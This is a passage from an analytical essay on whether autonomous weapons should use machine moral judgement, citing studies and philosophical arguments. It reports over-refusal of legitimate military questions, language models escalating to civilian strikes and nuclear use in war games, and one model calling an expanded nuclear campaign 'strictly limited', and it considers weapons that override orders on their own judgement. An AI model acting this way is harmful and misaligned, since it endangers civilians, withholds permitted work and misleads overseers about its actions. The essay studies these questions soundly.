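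Anthropic published a much longer document for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith list several Claude models as contributors to *Claude's constitution*, so the models had a small part in setting their own standard. Lawfare reads the document as virtue ethics because it relies more on sound values and good judgement than on clear rules and decision procedures. It's still a hybrid in Wallach and Allen's sense. The Decoder reports that it keeps some absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, and ranks safety above ethics for now. So Anthropic argues strongly for machine judgement but doesn't yet trust it to override these limits.

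The developer chooses the text, the principles, the raters and the constraints, but none of these specifies what to do about the man with the long object. A trained model's output about him depends on how it generalises from all that material, and nobody chose that output or can fully trace how the model produced it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. It is therefore harder to identify who is responsible for the standard than it is with a firing threshold, which an engineer can look up.

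### Asking for what people would want

Some philosophers have proposed letting systems far beyond human ability work out the right ethical standard. The makers would specify a process for finding the standard, rather than the standard itself, and the system would carry out that process. Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014).

The best-known version dates from 2004, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in his essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that such a system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The volition is extrapolated because it is what people would want after learning and reflecting, which may differ from what they want today. It is coherent where those wishes agree, and the system should hold back where they conflict. In 1948 the system would have tried to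 work out what people would think of shooting hostages if they had reflected for longer and understood the victims better.

Bostrom discusses telling the system to do whatever is morally right and letting it discover what that is. A less demanding option is to have it rule out everything morally impermissible and choose among what is left by people's extrapolated wishes. He argues that a superintelligence would probably have better-founded beliefs than ours on most subjects, perhaps including ethics, so its makers would do well to defer to it and avoid making their own mistakes permanent.

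Nobody knows how to program any of this, and weapons pose a particular problem because humanity includes the enemy. A system that acted on everyone's reflective wishes would count those of the soldiers it was aiming at and their families, and it might well conclude that both sides would want it to stop. That could be an excellent outcome, but a defence ministry that bought such a system would not be getting a weapon. The ministry could extrapolate only its own citizens' wishes, but then the system would favour one side from the start, and the claim that it is wiser than its makers would be much weaker.

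Checking the answer is also hard. If the system is wise enough to correct its makers, they may be unable to tell a correction from a malfunction. Researchers can at least check today's models for simpler faults, such as inconsistent answers to the same question.

### How steady the verdicts are

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and then on nearly 30,000 altered versions. The researchers first measured how much each model's verdicts varied when the dilemma stayed the same. Dilemmas with more varied verdicts also tended to be the ones where an alteration later flipped the verdict, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. An army could therefore ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning.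 But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so agreement would be weak evidence that a verdict would survive changes to the dilemma.

Some variation in a model's answers is acceptable, since utilitarians and Kantians disagree too. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test that fixes the ethical stance and makes only small changes to the scenario, so that disagreement between theories can't explain a change of answer.

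Even perfect consistency would not make a machine's moral judgments valid. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests the two properties separately. To measure consistency, it reverses the order of the options in 1,267 moral scenarios and checks whether the verdict changes. To measure validity, it uses 1,391 advice posts to check whether a model simply sides with the narrator, and 709 fables to check whether it finds the accepted moral. It finds that models trained to reward their own moral arguments become, in the words of its subtitle, "decisive but pliable". This is a bad combination for a weapon, because someone who reports that everyone in a house is a fighter might get a firm answer whose correctness depends on whether the report is true.

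### Knowing the law and keeping to it

Language models answer questions about the rules of war quite accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, got 95.4% right and the weakest got 81.1%. Guessing among three options would give about 33%. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

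However, the test is easier than the job. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and the task is to name the main constraint on it. The correct answer is that the civilian harm must not be excessive. A commander would have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive, which the question doesn't require.

Models do much worse in simulations, where they have to act. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models, with the models playing nations over 14 turns. They picked from 30 actions, including strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets were an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city, so none required subtle legal analysis.

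| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

GPT-4o shared the top score for knowledge of the law and still attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars. The two studies used different prompts, but it's hard to attribute the whole gap to ignorance of the rules. The models also got more destructive as the crises went on. For strikes on dual-use and civilian targets, the average estimate of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

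These numbers do not measure how often a real system would bomb hospitals. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the casualty figures are rough averages from past attacks. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The differences between the models are more informative. A ministry that picked LLaMA over Gemini would also have picked a more violent standard of conduct, perhaps without realizing it because it was comparing prices.

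### Simulated nuclear crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five earlier language models play nations in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. The table shows, for each model, the share of its games in which it reached a given level.

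| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, which make it look the worst in the last column, came from the accident rule. No model ever made any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly.

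GPT-5.2 is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to test a model before trusting it. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Before one of its accidental all-out wars, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign and used the language of distinction to describe it, calling it "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater".

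There are reasons to discount these results. The prompts told the models to play leaders with particular temperaments, some of them risk-seeking, and a player who concedes tends to lose the game. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change. The study had no human players for comparison, and people might also fire missiles more freely in a game than in reality.

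A larger study with a plainer format found much more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of each model's answers.

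Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games but never recommended them in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The two studies tested different versions of Claude, but the format probably explains much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for advice at a single moment, while Payne's models had memories and were trying to beat rivals. An AGI weapon running a campaign would be more like a player in Payne's game, so good behaviour on single questions is weak evidence of how it would fight.

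Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would agree with itself about this often (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), so even infrequent departures from the usual answer can make five runs disagree on more than half the prompts. On 24% of prompts, models recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

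Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. States have different nuclear doctrines, so this gap need not be bias, and some answers for China cited its policy of no first use. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the study can show that the models are inconsistent but not that they are worse than generals.

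### What approval can teach

The record of what people say is a poor guide to what is right because it includes boasts, propaganda and thrillers. Payne's models often reasoned like Cold War strategists, about credibility and resolve, perhaps because much of the writing on nuclear crises is by or about such people. Similarly, a drone trained on officers' past decisions would learn their mistakes along with their skill, and Bellaby warns that it would make their biases seem neutral.

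Training on human ratings may not fix this. Suppose raters in 1948 had scored answers about executing hostages. If most of them accepted the law of the day, an answer listing the conditions under which it was lawful would have scored higher than one condemning the practice, and training would have pushed the model away from the better view. Supporters of machine judgement hope for a system wiser than its makers, but training that rewards agreement with the makers tends to remove the views on which a wiser system would disagree with them.

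The case can survive this objection, because people also learn their morals from flawed teachers, and some improve on what they were taught. Many opponents of slavery argued from principles that slave-owners professed, and a model trained on the same texts could identify the same contradiction. Raters can sometimes recognise a good argument that they would never have thought of. But this still relies on the raters, and their agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that they are good judges. It's hard to know how well they judge proportionality, because there are no agreed answers to check them against.

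### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby thinks a weapon with machine judgement fails however its makers build it. He distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, without supervision, from one that has autonomy, meaning it can reflect on its own values and change them.

The first kind may reach conclusions nobody expected, but it is bound by its code and training and can't reject the framework it was given. In his view, it therefore isn't a full moral agent and can't be blamed for a death. The blame stays with people who could neither predict nor control the decision.

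A machine with real autonomy could be to blame for its actions, but it would have to be free to question everything, including whether human lives matter most and whether its own side deserves to win. On Bellaby's account, a machine whose makers protect some principle from revision is only a more complicated automaton. But if they leave every principle open to revision, they can't know what it will conclude. A machine that took the right to life seriously and counted everyone equally might decide that killing its owners would save the most lives, or that hunger and disease mattered more than the war. Bellaby concludes that such a machine would be too unreliable to use as a weapon.

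Bellaby's standard for autonomy is very demanding, and humans probably don't meet it. No soldier chose her upbringing or instincts, and few could revise all their values at once. Bellaby replies that a soldier's limits are not built into her as a machine's are, but evolution gave her many traits she can't remove. If she is a moral agent despite these limits, a machine with some fixed values and some capacity to reflect might be one too. His two machines would then differ in degree, and makers could look for a design between them.

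Moving along that scale still involves the trade he describes, because every freedom that lets a machine correct its makers' errors also lets it make new ones. The war games suggest that today's models are badly placed on it, because an army that used one would get much of the unpredictability of a moral agent without the moral judgment. The models are already hard to predict, and one that changes its recommendation from conventional to nuclear when someone repeats the question hasn't reflected on its values.

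### A weapon that can refuse

A soldier can always refuse an order, as Bellaby notes, and armies expect her to do so if the order is plainly wrong. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot should do the same. They consider orders that are manifestly unlawful, breach the rules of engagement, or merely seem immoral.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* sets out the case against letting weapons refuse orders. A weapon might miss the context that makes a suspicious-looking order legal. An enemy might hack it, or disguise artillery as civilian buildings so that it refuses to fire. The right disguise could stop every drone that runs the same program, whereas a soldier who refuses an order takes only himself out of the attack. But an army of machines that can never refuse would carry out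 a massacre just as it would a lawful attack, and a commander planning a massacre would no longer need the consent of thousands of soldiers.

Refusal is more useful the better it tracks the law, and the evidence on current models is discouraging. Johns and colleagues found that refusals were rare in their test but tended to fall on serious matters, such as when troops may engage and how to handle detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues found far higher refusal rates, up to 98.2% on 221 legitimate military questions. However, they had picked questions that models were likely to refuse, and they work for a company that makes military models. LLaMA 3 8B refused some questions about the rules on when to fire, while LLaMA-3.1, a later model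 in the same family, attacked civilian targets in most of Drinkall's runs.

Models also follow bad rules when they can identify what is wrong with them. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with why the rule didn't deserve obedience, but this often didn't change whether they helped. The study used civilian rules and another AI judged the answers, but a weapon that could explain why an order was unlawful might likewise carry it out.

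Suppose engineers did much better, and a commander gives 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. Her weapon refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and, by mistake, 5% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones, so only about 15% of its refusals would be correct. If a refusal only cancels the attack, the weapon is still worth having as long as carrying out an unlawful attack is more than about 5.5 times as bad as losing a lawful one. Most people would say that shooting prisoners is far above that ratio. But when a gun is defending a ship from a missile, a single wrong refusal could kill the whole crew.

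The weapon could also respond to a doubtful order by holding fire, giving its reason and asking for a second decision, so a refusal would not have to cancel the attack. Most of the 50 mistakes would then do little harm when there is time to wait. Someone other than the officer who gave the order should make the second decision, since the refusal is meant to check her. The machine would then have only a veto, like Arkin's governor, but it could use its learned judgement to recognise something that the rule-writers did not list.

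In the drone case, a commander should want a weapon that can refuse in this limited way. If she orders it to fire after the man has put the object down, it could report that he may be surrendering and wait while another officer looks at the picture. If he was only resting his arms, she has lost a minute and may have lost a fighter. But if the drone holds fire because it has concluded that her country should not be fighting this war, a second look at the picture won't settle whether it is right. It might be, but she could not rely on it when planning a battle, and every other drone with the same software would probably have reached the same conclusion.

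## The case for keeping the judgement with people

Rules written in advance and machine judgement both leave the final decision to software. Many philosophers, lawyers and humanitarian organisations think a person has to make that decision, though they disagree about how close to the killing it must come. Many of them would object even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections to autonomous weapons that would apply even if the weapons never made mistakes. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were dissatisfied with objections that better engineering could answer, or that would count equally against driverless cars.

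### Whether judgement can become code

Their first argument is short:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to such a list.
3. So a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To reach a conclusion about war, they also need the premise that whoever decides to kill must be able to exercise moral judgement.

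The second premise has respectable support. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement uses general principles at all. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* gives examples that would trouble a programmer. In many parts of the world men carry guns as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. The programmer could add an exception for each, but if McDowell is right, applying those exceptions mechanically will also seem wrong in some cases.

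The first premise is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of cases, or could in theory copy the workings of a human brain. Language models already do something like inferring principles from cases. They run on step-by-step instructions, but those instructions don't list moral principles any more than a wiring diagram of the brain would. Purves and colleagues can still argue that judgement requires consciousness or practical wisdom, which they think no computer could have. But their argument would then depend on an unsettled question about minds rather than on codes, and the erratic verdicts of current models don't settle that question.

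A weapon without moral judgement might also do less harm than a soldier. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A weapon with no moral judgement picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick the wrong target 150 more times than the weapon. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and timing, so they need to explain why using the soldier could still be justified.

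### Killing for the right reasons

Their second argument tries to supply one:

1. A decision to kill is wrong in at least one respect unless whoever makes it acts for the right moral reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill but can't act for moral reasons.
3. So its killing is wrong in at least one respect, even when it picks the target a good soldier would have picked.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who enlists to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity but kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows every rule but doesn't care why the rules exist. Few people would want an army to recruit either man, even though each would kill the same people as a decent soldier. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it has neither good nor bad motives.

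Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that soldiers do not always act ideally either, and that some autonomous weapons could be morally preferable. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound. Purves and colleagues can answer that failing to screen a few sociopaths out of an army is different from deploying them as a matter of policy. This is fair, but part of our unease about the sociopath is surely that he might break the rules when nobody is watching. If we imagine that he never will, the unease weakens.

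The second premise is also open to challenge, because a person can make the decision instead of the weapon. People don't object that an artillery shell has no reasons for what it does, because the gunner has them. *A case for "killer robots"* describes a reply of this kind by Burri (2018). If a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where she can tell that the harm it does will almost always be permissible, the weapon doesn't have to be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning.

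Purves and colleagues would say that an autonomous weapon makes a choice that a shell doesn't. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine that could spare children would be open to an objection that an ordinary landmine escapes, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that this mine might still be better overall, since their objection is one strong reason among others and a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. That makes their position sensible, but it also means they haven't made a case for an absolute ban.

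### Dignity

The dignity argument concerns the person who is killed more than the state of mind of the killer. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, holds that people cannot legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human being has to make this decision and take on the cost of each life lost. Their shared argument goes roughly as follows:

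1. To treat someone as a person, you may kill him only if a person has considered whether to do so.
2. An autonomous weapon removes that consideration.
3. So it wrongs the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets.

Sparrow bases his version on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even in war we must direct what we do to someone at him as a subject, not merely at his situation. This requires some relationship between the attacker and the target. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* compares autonomous weapons to a machine judge, whom a defendant could hardly ask to go beyond the letter of the law.

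But much ordinary killing in war involves no such relationship. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a gunner who fires a mortar towards enemy positions and may never learn who died, or why that soldier died rather than another. NATO's pilots bombed Serbian targets in the Kosovo war from 15,000 feet without seeing the people below. Sparrow himself raises the same difficulty about cruise missiles and mines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. A critic could condemn artillery too, but that position leads towards pacifism.

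A narrower version of the dignity argument is stronger. When the man with the long object puts it down, he may be appealing to whoever is watching. A soldier at the corner of the street could respond to him, but a mortar crew two miles away could not. So an autonomous drone takes away the man's chance of a response if it replaces the soldier, and takes away much less if it replaces the mortar. This makes the dignity argument depend on what the drone replaces, which its supporters generally don't want.

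Victims may also care more about surviving than about who made the decision. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, because these people face a threat either way. He is right that their preference can't justify an attack, but if one will happen anyway, their preference is good evidence of which kind is worse for them. A father in the house beside the drone's target would presumably choose a 5% risk of a mistaken strike over a 20% risk, and it would be odd to overrule him for the sake of his dignity. This argument supports autonomous weapons only where they are safer, and nobody has shown that they are safer in a crowded town.

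Sparrow ends up defending a more modest claim, that sending a killer robot expresses disrespect because the public finds such weapons revolting. He argues that what expresses contempt is partly a matter of convention, and that expressing contempt for an enemy's humanity can be wrong even when it causes him no pain, as when soldiers mutilate his corpse. He needs an argument like this because a weapon's effects on civilians don't always show that it is evil in itself. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his rejoinder to two critics, notes that even anti-personnel mines can protect a base from inside a marked and fenced area.

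Sparrow admits that appealing to convention makes the case weaker than critics might like. Leveringhaus distrusts what he calls the "Yuck" factor, since people recoil from harmless things and tolerate terrible ones. Revulsion also varies with circumstances. In two survey experiments on the American public that Horowitz published in 2016, support for the weapons rose when they would protect American troops or when other countries might develop them. If the wrongness depends on public feeling, enough advertising could make the same killing respectful. Revulsion is a reason to examine whether these weapons are wrong, but it is weak evidence that they are.

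### The power to spare

Leveringhaus's own argument relies on neither dignity nor disgust. A soldier can always decide not to kill, even when killing would be lawful. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half dressed and holding up his trousers. The man had no legal claim to be spared, but it was still good that Orwell spared him. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a lawful target, it will carry out its programming, and nobody can decide to spare the target.

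The discretion that lets soldiers show mercy also lets them commit massacres. But an army could allow only the mercy by letting a person stop an attack and, as Arkin and colleagues suggested, giving her no way to override the software's veto of an attack.

Leveringhaus acknowledges that this argument has limits. It isn't based on a right held by the enemy soldier, so saving enough lives could outweigh it. He also concedes that a bomber pilot already has little chance to reconsider.

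### Duties that stay with people

The International Committee of the Red Cross reached a similar position in 2018 for different reasons. It maintains that the obligations people have when they use force "cannot, by definition, be transferred to machines, algorithms or weapon systems". It concludes that there must be a sufficiently close connection between what the person activating a weapon intends and what happens in the particular attack, so it is not enough that people built the weapon and switched it on.

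The premise is hard to deny, since a computer can't owe anybody anything, at least not yet. But people can hand over a task and still keep the duty. A hospital that uses an automatic pump to deliver a drug keeps its duty to the patient, and may fulfil it better with the pump than with a tired nurse. So it doesn't follow from the premise alone that a person must choose each target, only that somebody must be in a position to know that the weapon will do what her duties require.

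This is close to what the ICRC asked for. The ICRC would permit some autonomy, with limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the weapon's unpredictability, and with people able to supervise the weapon and turn it off. Its strongest ethical concerns were about weapons that target people directly, rather than missiles or vehicles. It thought these concerns might rule such weapons out, and in 2021 it recommended prohibiting them.

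### When control is meaningful

Many people who hold this position sum it up as "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 put into circulation in 2013. For years it had no detailed theory behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by borrowing from the philosophy of free will.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that we are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is our own. We don't blame an agoraphobic who sees an injured man in the street and knows he ought to help but can't go outside, because the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. They then treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions.

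The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Testing this requires asking what the system would have done in different circumstances, such as whether it would have detected children at the target and held fire. Tracking failed in an image classifier that seemed able to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually relying on snow in the background.

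The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition, which is one way a responsibility gap can arise.

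Neither condition requires someone to approve each shot. Asaro thinks a person must decide shortly before each attack. Roorda thinks it's enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. A general would have to know, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could hack it.

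Suppose the commander in the drone case wants to stop fighters and spare anyone who surrenders. Tracking requires the drone to hold fire because the man may be surrendering. A drone that had only learned to spare men near houses would also hold fire, but it would do so because of the house, just as the classifier relied on snow.

Tracing depends on whether the commander knows how engineers calibrated the software, because in a town with few fighters, a man who scores 0.9 could have only about a 0.16 probability of being a fighter. An operator who trusts the screen and presses the button is present, but she doesn't know how likely the man is to be a fighter. A commander who knows about the calibration, confines the drone to a stretch of front where half the people are fighters, and recalls it after an hour could satisfy the tracing condition without ever seeing the man. So on this account,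 having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

The account also doesn't guarantee that the person in control behaves well. A commander who knows that her weapon can't distinguish civilians from fighters, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, satisfies both conditions. Meaningful control ensures only that someone understands the attack and can answer for it.

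### What people do when a machine advises them

Much of the benefit of keeping the judgement with people is lost if they approve whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, against 97% for those with only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, though they knew that the gauges were completely reliable.

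The two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) are closer to the drone case. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to classify one and decide whether to fire a missile at it. After each first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer more than half the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Participants had already answered once before they heard from the robot, so making an operator judge first may not protect her judgement.

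These were volunteers with nothing at stake, and professionals may do better. But *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who got sound advice from a language model averaged about 85% on a set of written cases, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases averaged about 73%.

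In the earlier example of the town, the drone's classifier flagged 68 people as fighters, of whom 49 were civilians. Suppose an operator looking at the pictures would recognise 70% of these civilians but mistake 10% of the fighters for civilians. Suppose also that she defers to the classifier in 60% of the cases where she disagrees with it, roughly as people did in the robot experiments.

| Review of the 68 flags | Civilians attacked | Fighters wrongly spared |
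|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0 |
| The operator keeps to her own view | About 15 | About 2 |
| The operator gives way 60% of the time | About 35 | About 1 |

In the last row, the reviewer still saves 14 people, so even a biased reviewer may be worth having. But 20 civilians die who would have lived if she had trusted her own judgement, and a report on the operation could truthfully state that a human approved every strike.

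If the software recognises fighters better than the operator does, she would save lives by deferring to it on that question, and this will become more common as the technology improves. But its score covers only whether the man is a fighter. If she also treats proportionality and precaution as settled, nobody has judged them.

Some writers think the machine also changes how responsible people feel. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a "moral buffer" that autonomous weapons create. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, reports a conference talk in which Asaro claimed that the less predictable a weapon is, the less responsible commanders feel for it. This is plausible, but the experiments above measured what people chose, not how responsible they felt.

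### Sixty seconds and twenty seconds

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew could have stopped the attack, but according to the British inquiry they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

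The best-known reporting on AI-assisted targeting, Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) in +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, someone might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, although a sample had suggested that about 10% of the names were wrong. At that speed, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, and the check would have caught only the women among them.

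The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify terrorists and describing its systems as tools for analysts, who had to make their own checks. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't verify the timings. As the officers described it, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people chose to launch each attack. Defenders of human judgement usually recommend this arrangement, but if the officers were right, the people involved exercised very little judgement.

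### Time, information and training

The time a person needs depends on what she has to find out, so no single number of seconds can be correct. At 20 seconds each, an operator could get through the 68 people flagged in the town in 23 minutes. At five minutes each, she would need almost six hours, and many of the fighters would be gone. An army that wants real judgement has to employ more operators or accept that fighters will get away. It also needs a working link to the weapon. Sparrow notes that satellites can carry only so much data, that an enemy can jam or destroy the link, and that submarines have to keep silent to avoid detection. These are some of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

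When a missile is seconds from a ship, no one has time to deliberate. An officer has to make the judgement earlier, by considering what else is flying nearby and deciding whether to switch the defences on. This is easier to accept because the intended target is a missile, not a person, although the crew of the Tornado died in such a case.

The operator also needs information that the machine's score doesn't contain. With only a number and a still image, she could confirm what the software found but not notice what it missed. For the man with the long object, she would need the video, what share of people in the district are fighters, and whatever anyone knows about the house. She should also know which signs of surrender the software can't recognise. If she has to justify each refusal in writing but not each approval, she will probably approve more.

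A short training course could take operators from distrusting an AI's advice to trusting it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

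Operators probably need practice at catching the machine's mistakes. Airport security software tests screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images and recording whether they notice. An army could similarly plant known civilians among the proposed targets in its exercises and count how many the operators reject. In Davey's account, Asaro wants commanders to demonstrate that they can control a system before they use it in war. The rejection rate would be one way to check this, and an operator who approved 35 of 49 planted civilians would not have demonstrated control.

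## The case for leaving the standard to governments and law

A commander with full control of her weapon still needs to know whom she may attack and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. In a democracy, the obvious people to decide this are the elected government, the legislature and the diplomats who negotiate treaties. On this view, companies should build what the law allows and leave the ethics to people voters can remove. Opponents argue that a company may refuse to supply its technology for a use it thinks is unsafe or wrong, even if the use is lawful. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this, first in negotiations and then in two courts.

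### Why the state should decide

The main argument is that governments can be held accountable. If a minister approves a weapon with L = 4 and it kills too many civilians, parliament can question him and voters can replace his government. They have no such power over a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

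An army also needs one standard. Suppose it buys drones from two firms, one of which sets the firing threshold at 0.80 and the other at 0.99. Both drones calculate a 0.9 probability that the man with the long object is a fighter. The first firm's drone shoots him and the second's doesn't, although the law and the commander's orders are the same. A government can prevent this by making both firms use the same threshold.

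Governments also usually know more about the war than their suppliers do. A supplier that hears of a strike on a farmhouse probably doesn't know that intelligence officers had located a rocket crew inside.

Finally, a company that can withhold its software from an unjust war can also withhold it from a just one, perhaps because it has factories in the enemy's country. People who welcome a refusal because they share the company's values might not want a company with the opposite politics to have the same power. This argument works even if governments are not especially wise.

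### Why a maker might refuse anyway

A company can refuse to sell a weapon without claiming any right to run the war, and the government can then buy elsewhere. If the company sells on stated conditions, the government at least knows what it is getting. But if the company sells a weapon and secretly keeps the power to switch it off, it could cause the government to lose a battle. The complaint about a private veto applies much more to a hidden switch than to an open refusal.

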